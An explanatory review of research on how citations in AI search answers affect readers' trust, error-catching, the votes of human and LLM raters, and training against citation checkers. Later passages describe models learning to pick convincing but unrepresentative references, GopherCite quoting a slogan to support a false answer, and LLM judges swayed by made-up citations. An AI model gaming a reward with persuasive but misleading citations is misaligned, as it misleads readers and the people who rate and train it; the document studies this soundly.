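Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.12 points. Both effects were small and only narrowly passed the strictest significance test (p = 0.03 and 0.04).

For seven of the questions, the researchers showed some participants an answer with one link replaced by a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could be chance. Li and Aral conclude that links create a "veneer of rigor" that makes people trust an answer even when the links are invalid. But replacing one link is a mild test, and the answer's text stayed the same, so participants had no new error to catch.

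The other two questions provide more direct evidence, because Google's answers to them were already faulty. The answer about fighting inflation recommended higher government spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about how governments fight deflation. Li and Aral left this topic out of their comparison of valid and invalid links, but it was one of only three on which adding links significantly raised trust. On vaccines, where the answer gave the wrong age range for a booster, links had no significant effect on trust.

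### What happens when the answer is wrong

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether links help people reject wrong answers. It used 12 yes-or-no or either-or questions with known answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer them. In the main experiment, 308 people answered eight questions each with help from an invented AI system called Theta. They weren't told that Theta was wrong half the time.

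The answers came in four forms, with or without an explanation and with or without three links. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, including those that argued for wrong answers. Perplexity supplied the links, and the researchers confirmed the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered correctly when Theta was wrong had rejected its answer.

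| What came with Theta's answer | Participants right when Theta was wrong | Participants right when Theta was right | Participants right if Theta were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 67.2% | 62.7% |
| Explanation only | 17.2% | 78.2% | 72.1% |
| Links only | 31.8% | 73.4% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 79.9% | 74.2% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming that people would respond to each answer the same way if Theta made fewer mistakes.

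With links alone, participants rejected more wrong answers and accepted more right ones. Explanations made participants more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong.

Search-backed answers already include an explanation, so the most relevant comparison is between explanations with and without links. Adding links raised the share of people who rejected a wrong answer from 17.2 to 23.1 percent. This is a useful gain, but more than three quarters of participants still accepted the wrong answer.

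The best form depends on how often the AI is right. Links alone work better if it is right less than about 57 percent of the time, and an explanation with links works better above that. When the AI is usually right, a persuasive explanation therefore helps readers on average, even though it makes the AI's remaining mistakes harder to catch.

These results are consistent with the trust experiments. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised participants' average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although 68 percent of them were still wrong. Links can therefore help some people catch a mistake while making the group as a whole more confident.

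Some participants caught mistakes without needing a link. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. Participants rejected 30.3 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 16.7 percent of those with consistent ones. The researchers hadn't planned these contradictions, so part of the gap may come from differences between the questions.

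Several features of the experiment limit how far the results apply to ordinary searches. The questions were hard, and their wrong answers were tempting. Without links or explanations, participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (78.2 percent) than when it was right (67.2 percent). The facts came from children's trivia books, so participants had little at stake. The links were also better than those in many deployed systems. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or poor links might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

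### How often people open the links

A link can't help someone verify an answer if they never open it. Researchers have measured this in several settings, with very different results.

| Study | Setting | What counted as a check | How often people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Ordinary Google searches | Clicking one of the first three links in an AI Overview | About 1% of visits |
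| Ding and colleagues | Participants' own questions in an experiment | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Students judging the accuracy of chatbot answers | Clicking a reference | About 12% for ChatGPT, the chatbot with the most checking |
| Kim and colleagues, main experiment | Hard questions with two possible answers | Clicking at least one link | 25.8% of answers with links |
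| Kim and colleagues, preliminary study | 16 people thinking aloud as they used ChatGPT | Clicking a source | 63.8% |

The figure for ordinary searches comes from *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, in which Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center analyzed a month of browsing by 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. About 18 percent of the searches produced an AI Overview.

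The true click rate is probably a little higher than 1 percent, because the researchers counted only the first three links in each overview. They also collected the overviews about two weeks after the month ended, so some may have differed from what people saw. Some people may have checked an overview by clicking an ordinary search result instead, which people did on 8 percent of visits. Even if clicks of both kinds were all checks, people would have checked on only about 9 percent of visits. Many of the clicks were probably visits to a website the person wanted anyway.

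When no overview appeared, people clicked on ordinary results almost twice as often (in 15 percent of visits) and were less likely to end their browsing session (16 percent compared with 26 percent). These differences remained after the researchers allowed for the length and wording of the searches. But this was not an experiment, so other differences between the searches might explain the gap. For example, someone who only wants a quick fact may be more likely both to get an overview and to stop after reading it.

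Ouyang and Narechania watched 12 undergraduates use nine chatbots and asked them to judge whether each answer was accurate, without mentioning the references. On every system, the students moved the mouse over references or clicked on them less than 25 percent of the time. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22 percent for moving the mouse over a reference and 12 percent for clicking. Average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most of the chatbots. Twelve students are too few to compare the systems, but the low rates are notable because the students' only task was to judge accuracy.

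People seem to check more when they know that someone is watching. In Kim and colleagues' research, participants who explained their thoughts aloud clicked on links about two and a half times as much as those in the online experiment. Most people in the online experiment (189 of 308) never clicked on a link, while 45 clicked on at least one in each of the four answers that had links.

A low overall rate would matter less if people opened the links mainly when an answer was wrong. Kim and colleagues found no sign of this. When answers had no explanations, participants clicked on links for 27.9 percent of the wrong answers and 28.2 percent of the right ones. With explanations, the rates were 22.1 and 25.0 percent. Ding and colleagues did find that people checked answers they trusted less, but this helps catch errors only if people distrust the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues chose their questions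 so that many people would not distrust the wrong answers.

When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked on a link were still right only 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but didn't click and 19.5 percent for those who had no links. Clicking may not explain the difference, because participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful. They also spent about twice as long on each question (2.11 minutes compared with 1.08).

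### Ways of showing the evidence

Opening a page and searching it for one fact takes effort. A system can reduce that effort by showing the relevant passage next to the claim, or by having a language model explain how the source supports it.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these options. They gave 162 people tables of facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers had replaced about 30 percent of the facts with plausible wrong ones. For example, one table had a Scottish study taking place in Alberta, Canada. Participants decided whether each fact was correct with one of three kinds of help:

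- the full article as a PDF, which they could search;
- the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the fact;
- an explanation of the fact by a language model, without the article.

| Help provided | Average time per correct verdict | Wrong facts caught | Right facts rejected | All verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 74% | 9% | 85.7% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 81% | 16% | 83.1% |
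| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 41% | 2% | 80.8% |

The two middle columns are calculations from the published averages, and they assume that exactly 30 percent of the facts were wrong.

Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, but they made different kinds of mistakes. People who read the model's explanations were the fastest, but they accepted more than half of the wrong facts and were as confident in their verdicts as the other groups. People who read the three paragraphs saved time and caught no fewer errors, but they rejected more correct facts, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't always contain the evidence.

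The design made the explanations especially misleading. The researchers told participants that "a different AI" would check each fact and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the fact. It sometimes argued against a wrong one anyway. A model asked for an impartial verdict would probably have misled fewer people. The result is still relevant to AI search, where the same model often writes both the claim and the sentences that make it sound reasonable.

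The three kinds of help led to similar accuracy for short facts, such as the location of a study, but people with the full article were significantly more accurate on lists and summaries than people with the model's explanation. A few paragraphs may not be enough to check a summary of a whole article.

This experiment shows how well people can check, but not how often they would choose to, because Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which a participant had barely opened the supporting material and replaced participants who did this repeatedly.

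The position of the links could affect how often people use them. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think*, had 372 people write short essays on policy questions with help from a chatbot that cited web pages. They compared four ways of showing the title, website and a short extract for each source:

| Display | Where the source details appear | Are they visible without any action? | Are they next to the claim? |
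|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a button above the answer | No | No |
| Hover card | In a box that opens when the mouse is over a citation | No | Yes |
| Footer | Below the answer | Yes | No |
| Aligned sidebar | Beside the text, level with each citation | Yes | Yes |

The hover cards let people check a source without interrupting their work. As the number of citations in answers grew, people with the sidebar wrote essays that showed better critical thinking and combined sources better than essays from the other groups.

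But a computer scored the essays, which addressed questions with no single correct answer, such as whether the US should provide universal health care. Participants also had to cite at least four sources and watch a video about how to use the source display. So we can't tell whether people doing an ordinary search would look at a sidebar, or whether it would help them notice a wrong date.

A system could also show readers the results of an automatic check. Li and Aral tested something similar by highlighting statements in green if they had valid references and in orange if there was conflicting evidence online. They added the colors by hand, but an attribution checker could add similar ones. Participants who saw highlighting trusted the answers 0.16 points less than those who saw plain text, and they spent about five seconds less on each page. Answers with only orange highlighting scored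 0.34 points lower than answers with both colors.

This lower trust may or may not be an improvement, because a useful warning would reduce trust only in the doubtful statement, and Li and Aral asked for ratings of whole answers. The shorter reading time could mean that people used the colors instead of checking for themselves. If so, their judgments would depend heavily on the checker's accuracy, and in some of the tests described earlier, a large share of the claims that checkers rejected were actually supported.

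### A simple model of the two effects

The following model uses invented numbers to show how links can both raise trust and help people catch errors. Suppose an answer is wrong and has links:

share of readers who catch the error = c × d₁ + (1 − c) × d₀

Here c is the share of readers who open a source, d₁ is the share of those readers who catch the error, and d₀ is the share of the other readers who catch it.

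Suppose 22 percent of readers would catch the error in an answer without links. Links make the answer look more reliable, so only 18 percent of readers who don't open one catch the error, compared with 60 percent of those who do. If 10 percent of readers open a link, the share of all readers who catch the error is 0.10 × 60 + 0.90 × 18, or 22.2 percent. The links make almost no difference overall because the benefit to readers who open them offsets the harm to the rest.

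The break-even point is the value of c at which links neither help nor harm:

break-even c = (share who catch the error without links − d₀) ÷ (d₁ − d₀)

With these numbers, the break-even share of readers who open a source is (22 − 18) ÷ (60 − 18), or 9.5 percent. If fewer readers open one, adding links leads more people to accept the wrong answer.

The assumed drop from 22 to 18 percent is the most important part of the model. The trust experiments give a rough idea of whether it is realistic. Suppose trust in an answer follows a bell curve, and people reject the answer if their trust falls below a fixed level. If 22 percent reject it without links, an increase in trust as large as the one Ding and colleagues found for valid citations would reduce that to about 18 percent. The smaller increase that Li and Aral found would reduce it to about 20 percent. But a trust rating is an imperfect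 guide to what people would do.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants who had links but didn't click on them caught 24.2 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 19.5 percent for participants without links. The difference is small enough to be chance. If it is real, links would help even people who don't open them, perhaps because seeing the addresses makes some people think twice about the answer. Either way, the result doesn't support the assumption that links make people who don't open them more gullible.

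The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Errors caught without links | With links, if 1% open one | If 10% open one | If 25% open one | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ = 60%, d₀ = 18% (the example above) | 22% | 18.4% | 22.2% | 28.5% | 9.5% |
| d₁ = 37%, as among people who clicked in the experiment by Kim and colleagues; d₀ = 18% | 22% | 18.2% | 19.9% | 22.8% | 21% |
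| d₁ = 81%, as with three paragraphs in the experiment by Irons and colleagues; d₀ = 18% | 22% | 18.6% | 24.3% | 33.8% | 6.3% |
| d₁ = 37%, d₀ = 24.2%, both from Kim and colleagues | 19.5% | 24.3% | 25.5% | 27.4% | None, because links always help |

If links do make people more trusting, the 1 percent click rate on AI Overviews is far below the break-even point in each of the first three rows. Showing the relevant passage beside the claim could lead more people to see the evidence and make those who see it more likely to spot the error.

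The model also depends on where the error came from. A reader who opens page 1 to check whether the Harrow Bridge opened in 1931 will find that date and become more confident in a false claim. But a reader who checks whether it was "the longest bridge in the country" will find "one of the longest" on the same page and can catch the mistake. If sources reveal only half of all errors, and readers who open a source catch 60 percent of those but only 10 percent of the rest, d₁ falls to 35 percent and the break-even point rises from 9.5 to about 24 percent.

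An experiment could measure d₀ directly by showing people ordinary search-backed answers, some of them wrong, and giving links to a randomly chosen half of them. The researchers should not tell participants to check the sources. Some of the wrong answers should misreport their sources, and others should repeat an error in the source. Reliably detecting a drop from 22 to 18 percent would take about 1,600 people in each group, with each person judging one wrong answer. Kim and colleagues had 308 responses for each combination of answer and display, too few to detect a difference of that size.

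## How citations affect the judgments of raters

A rater who prefers a wrong answer can have a wider effect than a reader who accepts one, because AI companies use raters' choices to rank and train models. Raters may be people or LLM judges, and they usually compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. If they reward answers for having links, regardless of what the linked pages contain, models that add more links will rise in the rankings.

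### From votes to coefficients

Public websites called arenas collect such choices on a large scale. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them or declares a tie. Researchers turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each AI model a strength, s:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

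Two equally strong models each win half the time. To estimate what a feature such as the number of citations contributes, researchers add it to the formula:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γ × d))

Here d is answer A's value on the feature minus answer B's, usually in standard deviations, and γ is the feature's coefficient. A regression finds the model strengths and coefficients that best fit the votes. With a coefficient of 0.2, an answer one standard deviation higher on the feature would beat an equally strong model's answer about 55 percent of the time.

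A positive coefficient doesn't prove that raters wanted the feature. Answers with more citations may also be better researched, and the coefficient for citations includes the effect of any such advantage that the regression doesn't control for.

### What the public preferred

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran an arena for search tools for seven weeks in spring 2025 and collected about 12,000 votes. People tended to prefer answers with more citations (coefficient 0.209), but the coefficient for length was larger, at 0.334.

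Miroyan and colleagues examined about 780 conversations to see whether the content of the cited pages affected users' judgments. Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into claim-link pairs, read the linked pages, and labeled each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it, or irrelevant to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting citations had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations.

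That may be right, but the similarity of the two coefficients is weaker evidence than it seems. With 780 comparisons, each has a margin of error of roughly 0.14, so raters could value supporting citations noticeably more than irrelevant ones. The lack of a measured effect for contradictions is uncertain for the same reason, especially if contradictions were rare.

The coefficients are also per standard deviation, not per citation. Suppose the standard deviation is six for supporting citations and two for irrelevant ones. One more supporting citation would then add about 0.05 and one more irrelevant citation about 0.14, so raters would be rewarding irrelevant citations more. If the standard deviations were swapped, raters would be rewarding supporting citations more.

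Answer length may explain part of both coefficients, since a longer answer has room for more citations of every kind. Miroyan and colleagues don't describe a correction for length in this part of the analysis.

The "irrelevant" label also covers different kinds of failure. The prompt reserved it for pages "completely irrelevant" to the claim, but had no label for a page on the right topic that doesn't state the claim. In the examples they checked, the researchers found pages on neighboring topics and claims that went slightly beyond their source. If an answer says the Harrow Bridge was the longest in the country and cites a page that calls it "one of the longest", the judge could well have labeled that citation irrelevant. A rater who accepted it would have missed a subtle error, which is different from ignoring an obviously unrelated page.

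After adjusting for the number of citations, answers that cited programming sites, community blogs or social media did slightly better, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse (−0.071). In one example, a user with a question about sports news chose an answer based on a news outlet's sports pages over one based on Wikipedia because the sports pages were more up to date. That is a sensible reason to prefer a source, so not every effect of citations on votes is a bias.

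### What researchers preferred

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SciArena*, a similar arena for questions about scientific literature. They recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and trained them for an hour. The models answered from the same 30 retrieved passages, and the program removed bold text, bullet points and other formatting that might sway the votes. The model o4-mini then judged whether the citations supported the answers.

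The table gives the coefficients from both arenas. Each percentage is the chance that an answer beats one from an equally strong model when it leads by one standard deviation on that feature, assuming that both teams scaled the features in standard deviations.

| An answer with more... | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| citations in total | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| supporting citations | 0.29 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
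| irrelevant citations | 0.27 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), counted together with contradicting ones |
| contradicting citations | Not significant | Counted with irrelevant ones |
| text | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |

The researchers rewarded citations that supported the answer and penalized those that didn't. The number of citations hardly mattered.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 SciArena votes in more detail. Besides the number of citations, they measured how evenly an answer spreads them over its sources:

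diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i. The Harrow Bridge answer has five citations, two to page 1 and one each to pages 2, 3 and 4, so its diversity is 1.92. If all five went to page 1, the diversity would be 0. A sixth citation to page 1 would lower it to 1.79, while a citation to a new page would raise it to 2.25.

An increase of one standard deviation in citation diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. The regression held the other variables constant when estimating each effect, so the researchers who rated the answers seem to have disliked repeated links to the same few papers. The sources' publication dates made no significant difference.

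The negative effect of citation count seems to conflict with the small positive coefficient Zhao and colleagues found on the same platform. Hou and colleagues used only some of the votes, and they adjusted for diversity and for how much content an answer had that its rival lacked. An effect that changes sign when the regression includes other features is a weak basis for advice on how many links to add. Hou and colleagues also didn't check whether the citations supported the claims.

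The same pattern appeared in 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, where 31 annotators with PhD-level expertise had chosen between two answers. Diversity of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points, while the number of citations lowered it by 6.5 and numbered citations that didn't match the reference list lowered it by 10.1. But every pair compared the same two models, and the regression had no term for which model wrote which answer. If one model was better and also cited a wider range of sources, the regression would attribute the model's other strengths to diversity.

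### Why the arenas disagree

Expertise is the most obvious explanation. A researcher who sees an author's name and a year may recognize the paper and know, without opening it, that it is about something else, but a member of the public asking about an unfamiliar subject usually can't. The researchers could also open the cited sources, but so can anyone with a working link, and people seldom do, even when their task is to judge accuracy.

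How the systems get their pages may matter as much as who the raters are. In Search Arena, each system ran its own search, so an answer with many citations may have come from a more thorough search. One Perplexity model won 63.9 percent of its comparisons when it could use more search results and 57.6 percent with the medium setting. In SciArena, both models received the same passages, so a longer list of citations wasn't a sign of better searching. Some of the public's apparent liking for citations could therefore be a reasonable preference for better-researched answers.

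The questions also differed. Factual lookups made up 19.3 percent of the Search Arena questions, and many of the others asked for advice, recommendations or creative writing. The number of citations affected raters' judgments most when the question asked for analysis, and had no significant effect when it asked for practical guidance. SciArena's questions were all about research, most often about a concept, the state of a field or its open problems.

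Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, reproduced the positive effect of citation count in the full Search Arena data. In the 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited at least one news source, answer length still mattered, but the number of citations no longer had a significant effect. The political leaning and quality of the news outlets had no significant effect either.

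Although this sample is smaller, its 1,534 votes give a margin of error of roughly 0.10, which should usually be enough to detect an effect of 0.209, so the real effect in this group is probably smaller. One possible reason is that the selection removed every pair in which one answer had no citations. If people mainly reward an answer for having any citations, the effect would shrink once both answers have them. Ding and colleagues similarly found that single readers trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

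All of these studies are observational, so they can't separate the explanations. An experiment could separate them by showing experts and the public the same pairs of answers, with citations randomly replaced by irrelevant ones.

### Language models as raters

Many developers use LLM judges instead of people because they are cheaper. In 2024, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested whether an invented reference could change such a judge's mind:

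1. The judge compared two answers and chose one.
2. GPT-4 added a made-up citation, such as a book with an author and page number, to the worse answer. The rest of the text stayed the same.
3. The judge compared the two answers again.
4. To measure ordinary inconsistency, the judge also repeated some comparisons with no change.

Across 150 pairs, the six judges kept their original choice in 66 to 87 percent of cases after a fake citation was added, compared with 86 to 93 percent when nothing was changed. ChatGPT's rate fell most, from 91 to 66 percent, while GPT-4 Turbo's barely changed (86 to 85 percent). These gaps are approximate because the comparisons without changes came from a larger set. Fake web addresses affected the judges less than fake books or quotations.

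Newer models have replaced all six judges, so the rates are out of date, but the method is still useful. The judges in this test sometimes admitted that they preferred an answer because it had citations. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) found a less visible influence. They added labels such as "written by a human expert in the field" or "written recently (in 2025)" to answers. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62 percent of the time when it had the expert label and the other came from an unknown source, and 44 percent with the labels swapped. Date labels had a larger effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 percent of the time when it was dated 2025 and the other 1950, and 42 percent with the dates swapped. The judges' explanations never mentioned the labels. The labels were on whole answers, not citations, but a citation also carries names and dates, so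 a judge's explanation is not a reliable way to find out whether citations influenced it.

Hou and colleagues compared four open-weight judges with the human researchers on the same SciArena pairs. The judges saw only the question and the two answers and couldn't open any source. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

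| Rater | Citation diversity | Number of citations | Length | Content the other answer lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2* | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | +1.4* | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | −0.4* | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0* | +9.2 |

\* Not statistically significant.

All four judges rewarded diverse citations more than people did, but they scored the number of citations differently. Skywork penalized extra citations far more than the researchers did, while Gemma and Qwen neither rewarded nor penalized them. Skywork was also the only judge trained specifically to score answers for use in training, and the only one that didn't favor longer answers. Replacing one judge with another may therefore change which citation habits score highest, even if both judges agree with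 people equally often.

In a second experiment to test what the judges noticed, Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left the answer unchanged. Replacing the publication years with wrong ones or shuffling the words in the titles lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses among the references, so that titles no longer matched their links, would harm a reader who clicks far more than a wrong year would. But it lowered the judges' preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for only two of the judges.

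The judges also penalized random past years more than future years, although a paper from the future can't exist. Perhaps the random years made the sources look old, which would fit the preference for recent dates that Marioriyad and colleagues found. On the unaltered ResearchQA answers, the human annotators significantly penalized mismatches between the numbered citations and the reference list, but none of the four judges did. A short program could find such mismatches.

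Instructions seem to do little to change these habits. When Hou and colleagues told the judges not to let length influence them, at least 97 percent of the verdicts stayed the same. Using stronger judges does not fully solve the problem either. Of the models Zhao and colleagues tested on 2,000 SciArena votes, the best, o3, agreed with the human vote 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

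### A grading procedure that uses a checker

Hou and colleagues suggest giving raters clear criteria for citations and tools that show them the relevant passages, but they didn't test this. An attribution checker could supply the passages. Suppose raters compare the Harrow Bridge answer with a rival that has no links: "It opened in 1932, and about 9,000 vehicles cross it each day." Both facts in the rival are true. The procedure has five steps:

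1. **Check before rating.** Save the cited pages and run the checker on both answers, including the claims that have no citation.
2. **Show the evidence, not the verdict.** Next to each claim, show the passage that best supports it, or a note such as "No supporting passage found in the cited pages". For "the longest bridge in the country", raters would see "one of the longest" and could judge for themselves.
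3. **Ask separate questions.** Ask whether each important claim is correct, whether its source supports it, and which answer is more useful. Ask for an overall preference last. Raters need permission to search beyond the cited pages and an option to answer "can't tell".
4. **Hide the citations from some raters.** Show a randomly chosen half of the raters the same answers without links, source lists or phrases such as "according to the city archive". Ask them only about correctness, usefulness and overall preference.
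5. **Plant some errors.** Include pairs in which a citation doesn't support its claim, and others in which a well-supported claim is false. The share that raters catch shows how far to trust the rest of their votes.

The question about correctness is necessary because the display could otherwise make raters' judgments less accurate. It would show a passage supporting the false date of 1931 and none supporting the correct date in the rival answer, so anyone who assumed that a supported claim was true would pick the wrong answer.

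Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, mostly in other settings.

| Step | Evidence so far | What remains reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Check before rating | Studies have compared checkers' verdicts with human labels. | That a checker's output leads to better votes |
| Show passages | Irons and colleagues tested this on single readers, with mixed results. | That this also helps people who compare two answers |
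| Withhold the verdict | At TREC, human judges agreed with GPT-4o more often when they saw its label first. | That withholding it makes the final votes more accurate |
| Ask separate questions | Liu and colleagues collected separate ratings of helpfulness and citations. | That the extra questions improve the overall preference |
| Hide citations | Li and Aral did this with single readers and measured trust. | That the method works on votes between two answers |
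| Plant errors | Irons and colleagues did this with single readers. | That the catch rate predicts the quality of a rater's other votes |

In one comparison, Miroyan and colleagues hid citations to keep them from biasing the votes. They compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in a general-purpose arena. The version with search won 143 votes and lost 156, with 245 ties. But they didn't repeat the comparison with the citations visible, so the result doesn't show how many votes the links would have added.

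If raters prefer an answer more often when they can see its links, they aren't necessarily biased, because a good source is an advantage. The useful comparison is between answers whose citations pass the check and those whose citations fail it. These invented figures show how to read the results. Each is the share of votes for an answer with citations over one without.

| Answer's citations | Links hidden | Links shown | Links and passages shown |
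|---|---|---|---|
| Support the claims | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| Don't support the claims | 50% | 57% | 44% |

The second column of percentages would mean that raters reward links whether or not they support anything, as Miroyan and colleagues suspect. The last column would mean that raters can tell which links support the answer when they see the evidence. A company with such results should discard the votes from the middle condition, or correct them for the effect of the links, before using its votes to rank or train models. Reliably detecting a gap between 50 and 58 percent takes about 600 votes in each group, or 3,600 for all six cells of the table.

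The same design works for LLM judges and costs less. A program can put the passages into the prompt, remove the citations in a second run, and repeat both runs with the order of the answers reversed. The judge then has the evidence, which the four models in the SciArena comparison lacked. Hou and colleagues recommend giving judges access to the cited documents, but they leave open whether this brings the judges' votes closer to those of experts.

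## Training models against a citation checker

Developers can also use a checker to improve the answers a model gives. They can repair each answer before anyone sees it, which leaves the model unchanged, or use the checker's verdicts as a reward during training, so that the model learns to write answers that pass.

### Repairing an answer before anyone sees it

If a claim fails the check, a program can drop it, rewrite it to match the source, or look for a better source. For the third sentence of the Harrow Bridge answer, it could delete the sentence, change "the longest bridge" to "one of the longest bridges", or search for a page that confirms the record.

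Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, drop the claims that fail and build a new answer from those that pass. Their system works in three stages:

1. A language model answers the question from five retrieved passages and adds citations. The TRUE entailment classifier compares each statement with the passages it cites, joined together, and the program deletes the statements that fail.
2. The model looks at each passage alone and decides whether it helps to answer the question. If it does, the model writes an answer from that passage only. The classifier checks each statement against the passage, and the program labels the surviving statements with the passage's number.
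3. The model combines the surviving statements from both stages into one answer. Its instructions are to improve the order, remove repetition and merge citations without changing the meaning.

In the Harrow Bridge answer, the first stage would delete sentences 3 and 4. As before, this would raise the citation scores but remove a true fact and leave the wrong year in place.

Qian and colleagues compared this system with ordinary prompting on five small open-weight models. The table gives averages across the models. Correctness is the share of expected answers or claims that a response contains.

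| Question set | Correctness, ordinary prompting | Correctness, VeriCite | Citation F1, ordinary prompting | Citation F1, VeriCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) | 38.4 | 41.3 | 71.5 | 75.4 |
| ELI5 (requests for explanations) | 13.6 | 11.8 | 39.4 | 52.3 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 46.4 | 46.5 | 41.3 | 52.8 |
| MuSiQue (two to four steps of reasoning) | 12.4 | 11.8 | 19.7 | 29.6 |

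Citation scores rose on all four sets, but correctness rose clearly only on ASQA. On ELI5, correctness fell for every model, perhaps because the program deletes general statements that no single passage states, and explanations need them.

In a further test on ASQA with one of the models, Llama 3 8B, removing the classifier lowered citation F1 from 77.7 to 68.9 but left correctness at 41.6. Removing either of the first two stages lowered correctness by 2 to 3 points. The checker therefore improved the citations, while the better answers came from reading the passages twice. Citation F1 also depended on the checker. On 200 ASQA questions, it was 80.1 with the classifier, 79.2 with the much larger model DeepSeek-R1, and 73.0 when Llama checked its own statements.

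Some of the gain in citation scores may be artificial. Qian and colleagues took their scores from ALCE, which also relies on the TRUE classifier. If they kept ALCE's scorer, the same program both filtered and graded the answers. The system also doesn't recheck the final text, so it can miss new errors introduced in the third stage.

How well dropping claims works depends on the checker's accuracy. Deleting every claim rejected by the hypothetical checker in the earlier table of 1,000 claims would lower the unsupported share from 8 to 1.8 percent, but 46 of the 110 deleted claims would be supported.

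### When people did the checking

Before automatic checkers were good enough to train against, researchers paid people to judge the evidence. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web through a text-only browser. The model saved passages as it read and then wrote its answer from them. The passages were mainly there so that the people comparing answers could judge accuracy without doing their own research.

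A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict which answer people would prefer. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of human demonstrators with the same browser 56 percent of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69 percent of the time, even with citations removed to keep the Reddit comparison fair.

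In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) describe GopherCite, a similar system they built at DeepMind. It paired each answer with a quotation, which the software could force to match the page word for word. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. On factual questions, 50 percent of answers passed both tests when the model wrote one answer, and 80 percent passed when the system chose the best of 64. On requests for explanations, the best version reached 67 percent. When the system declined the 30 percent of questions with the lowest reward scores, the figures rose to about 90 percent for factual questions and 80 percent for explanations.

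Exact quotations didn't make the answers much more truthful. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3 percent of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2 percent truthful and informative, compared with 21.2 percent for the original model without quotations. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

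The researchers think the task itself encourages such answers. Hardly any page states that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model has little to quote for the true answer but can quote the slogan for the false one. They also warn that a cherry-picked quotation from one study can look convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several others failed to repeat its result.

Nakano and colleagues raise the same problem about their own training method, which rewards a model for choosing references that people find convincing, even if those references don't represent the evidence fairly. They saw early signs of this. For example, when asked whether a person who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

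### Using support as a reward

An automatic checker can replace the human judges and score millions of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Recent work often uses an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

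A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

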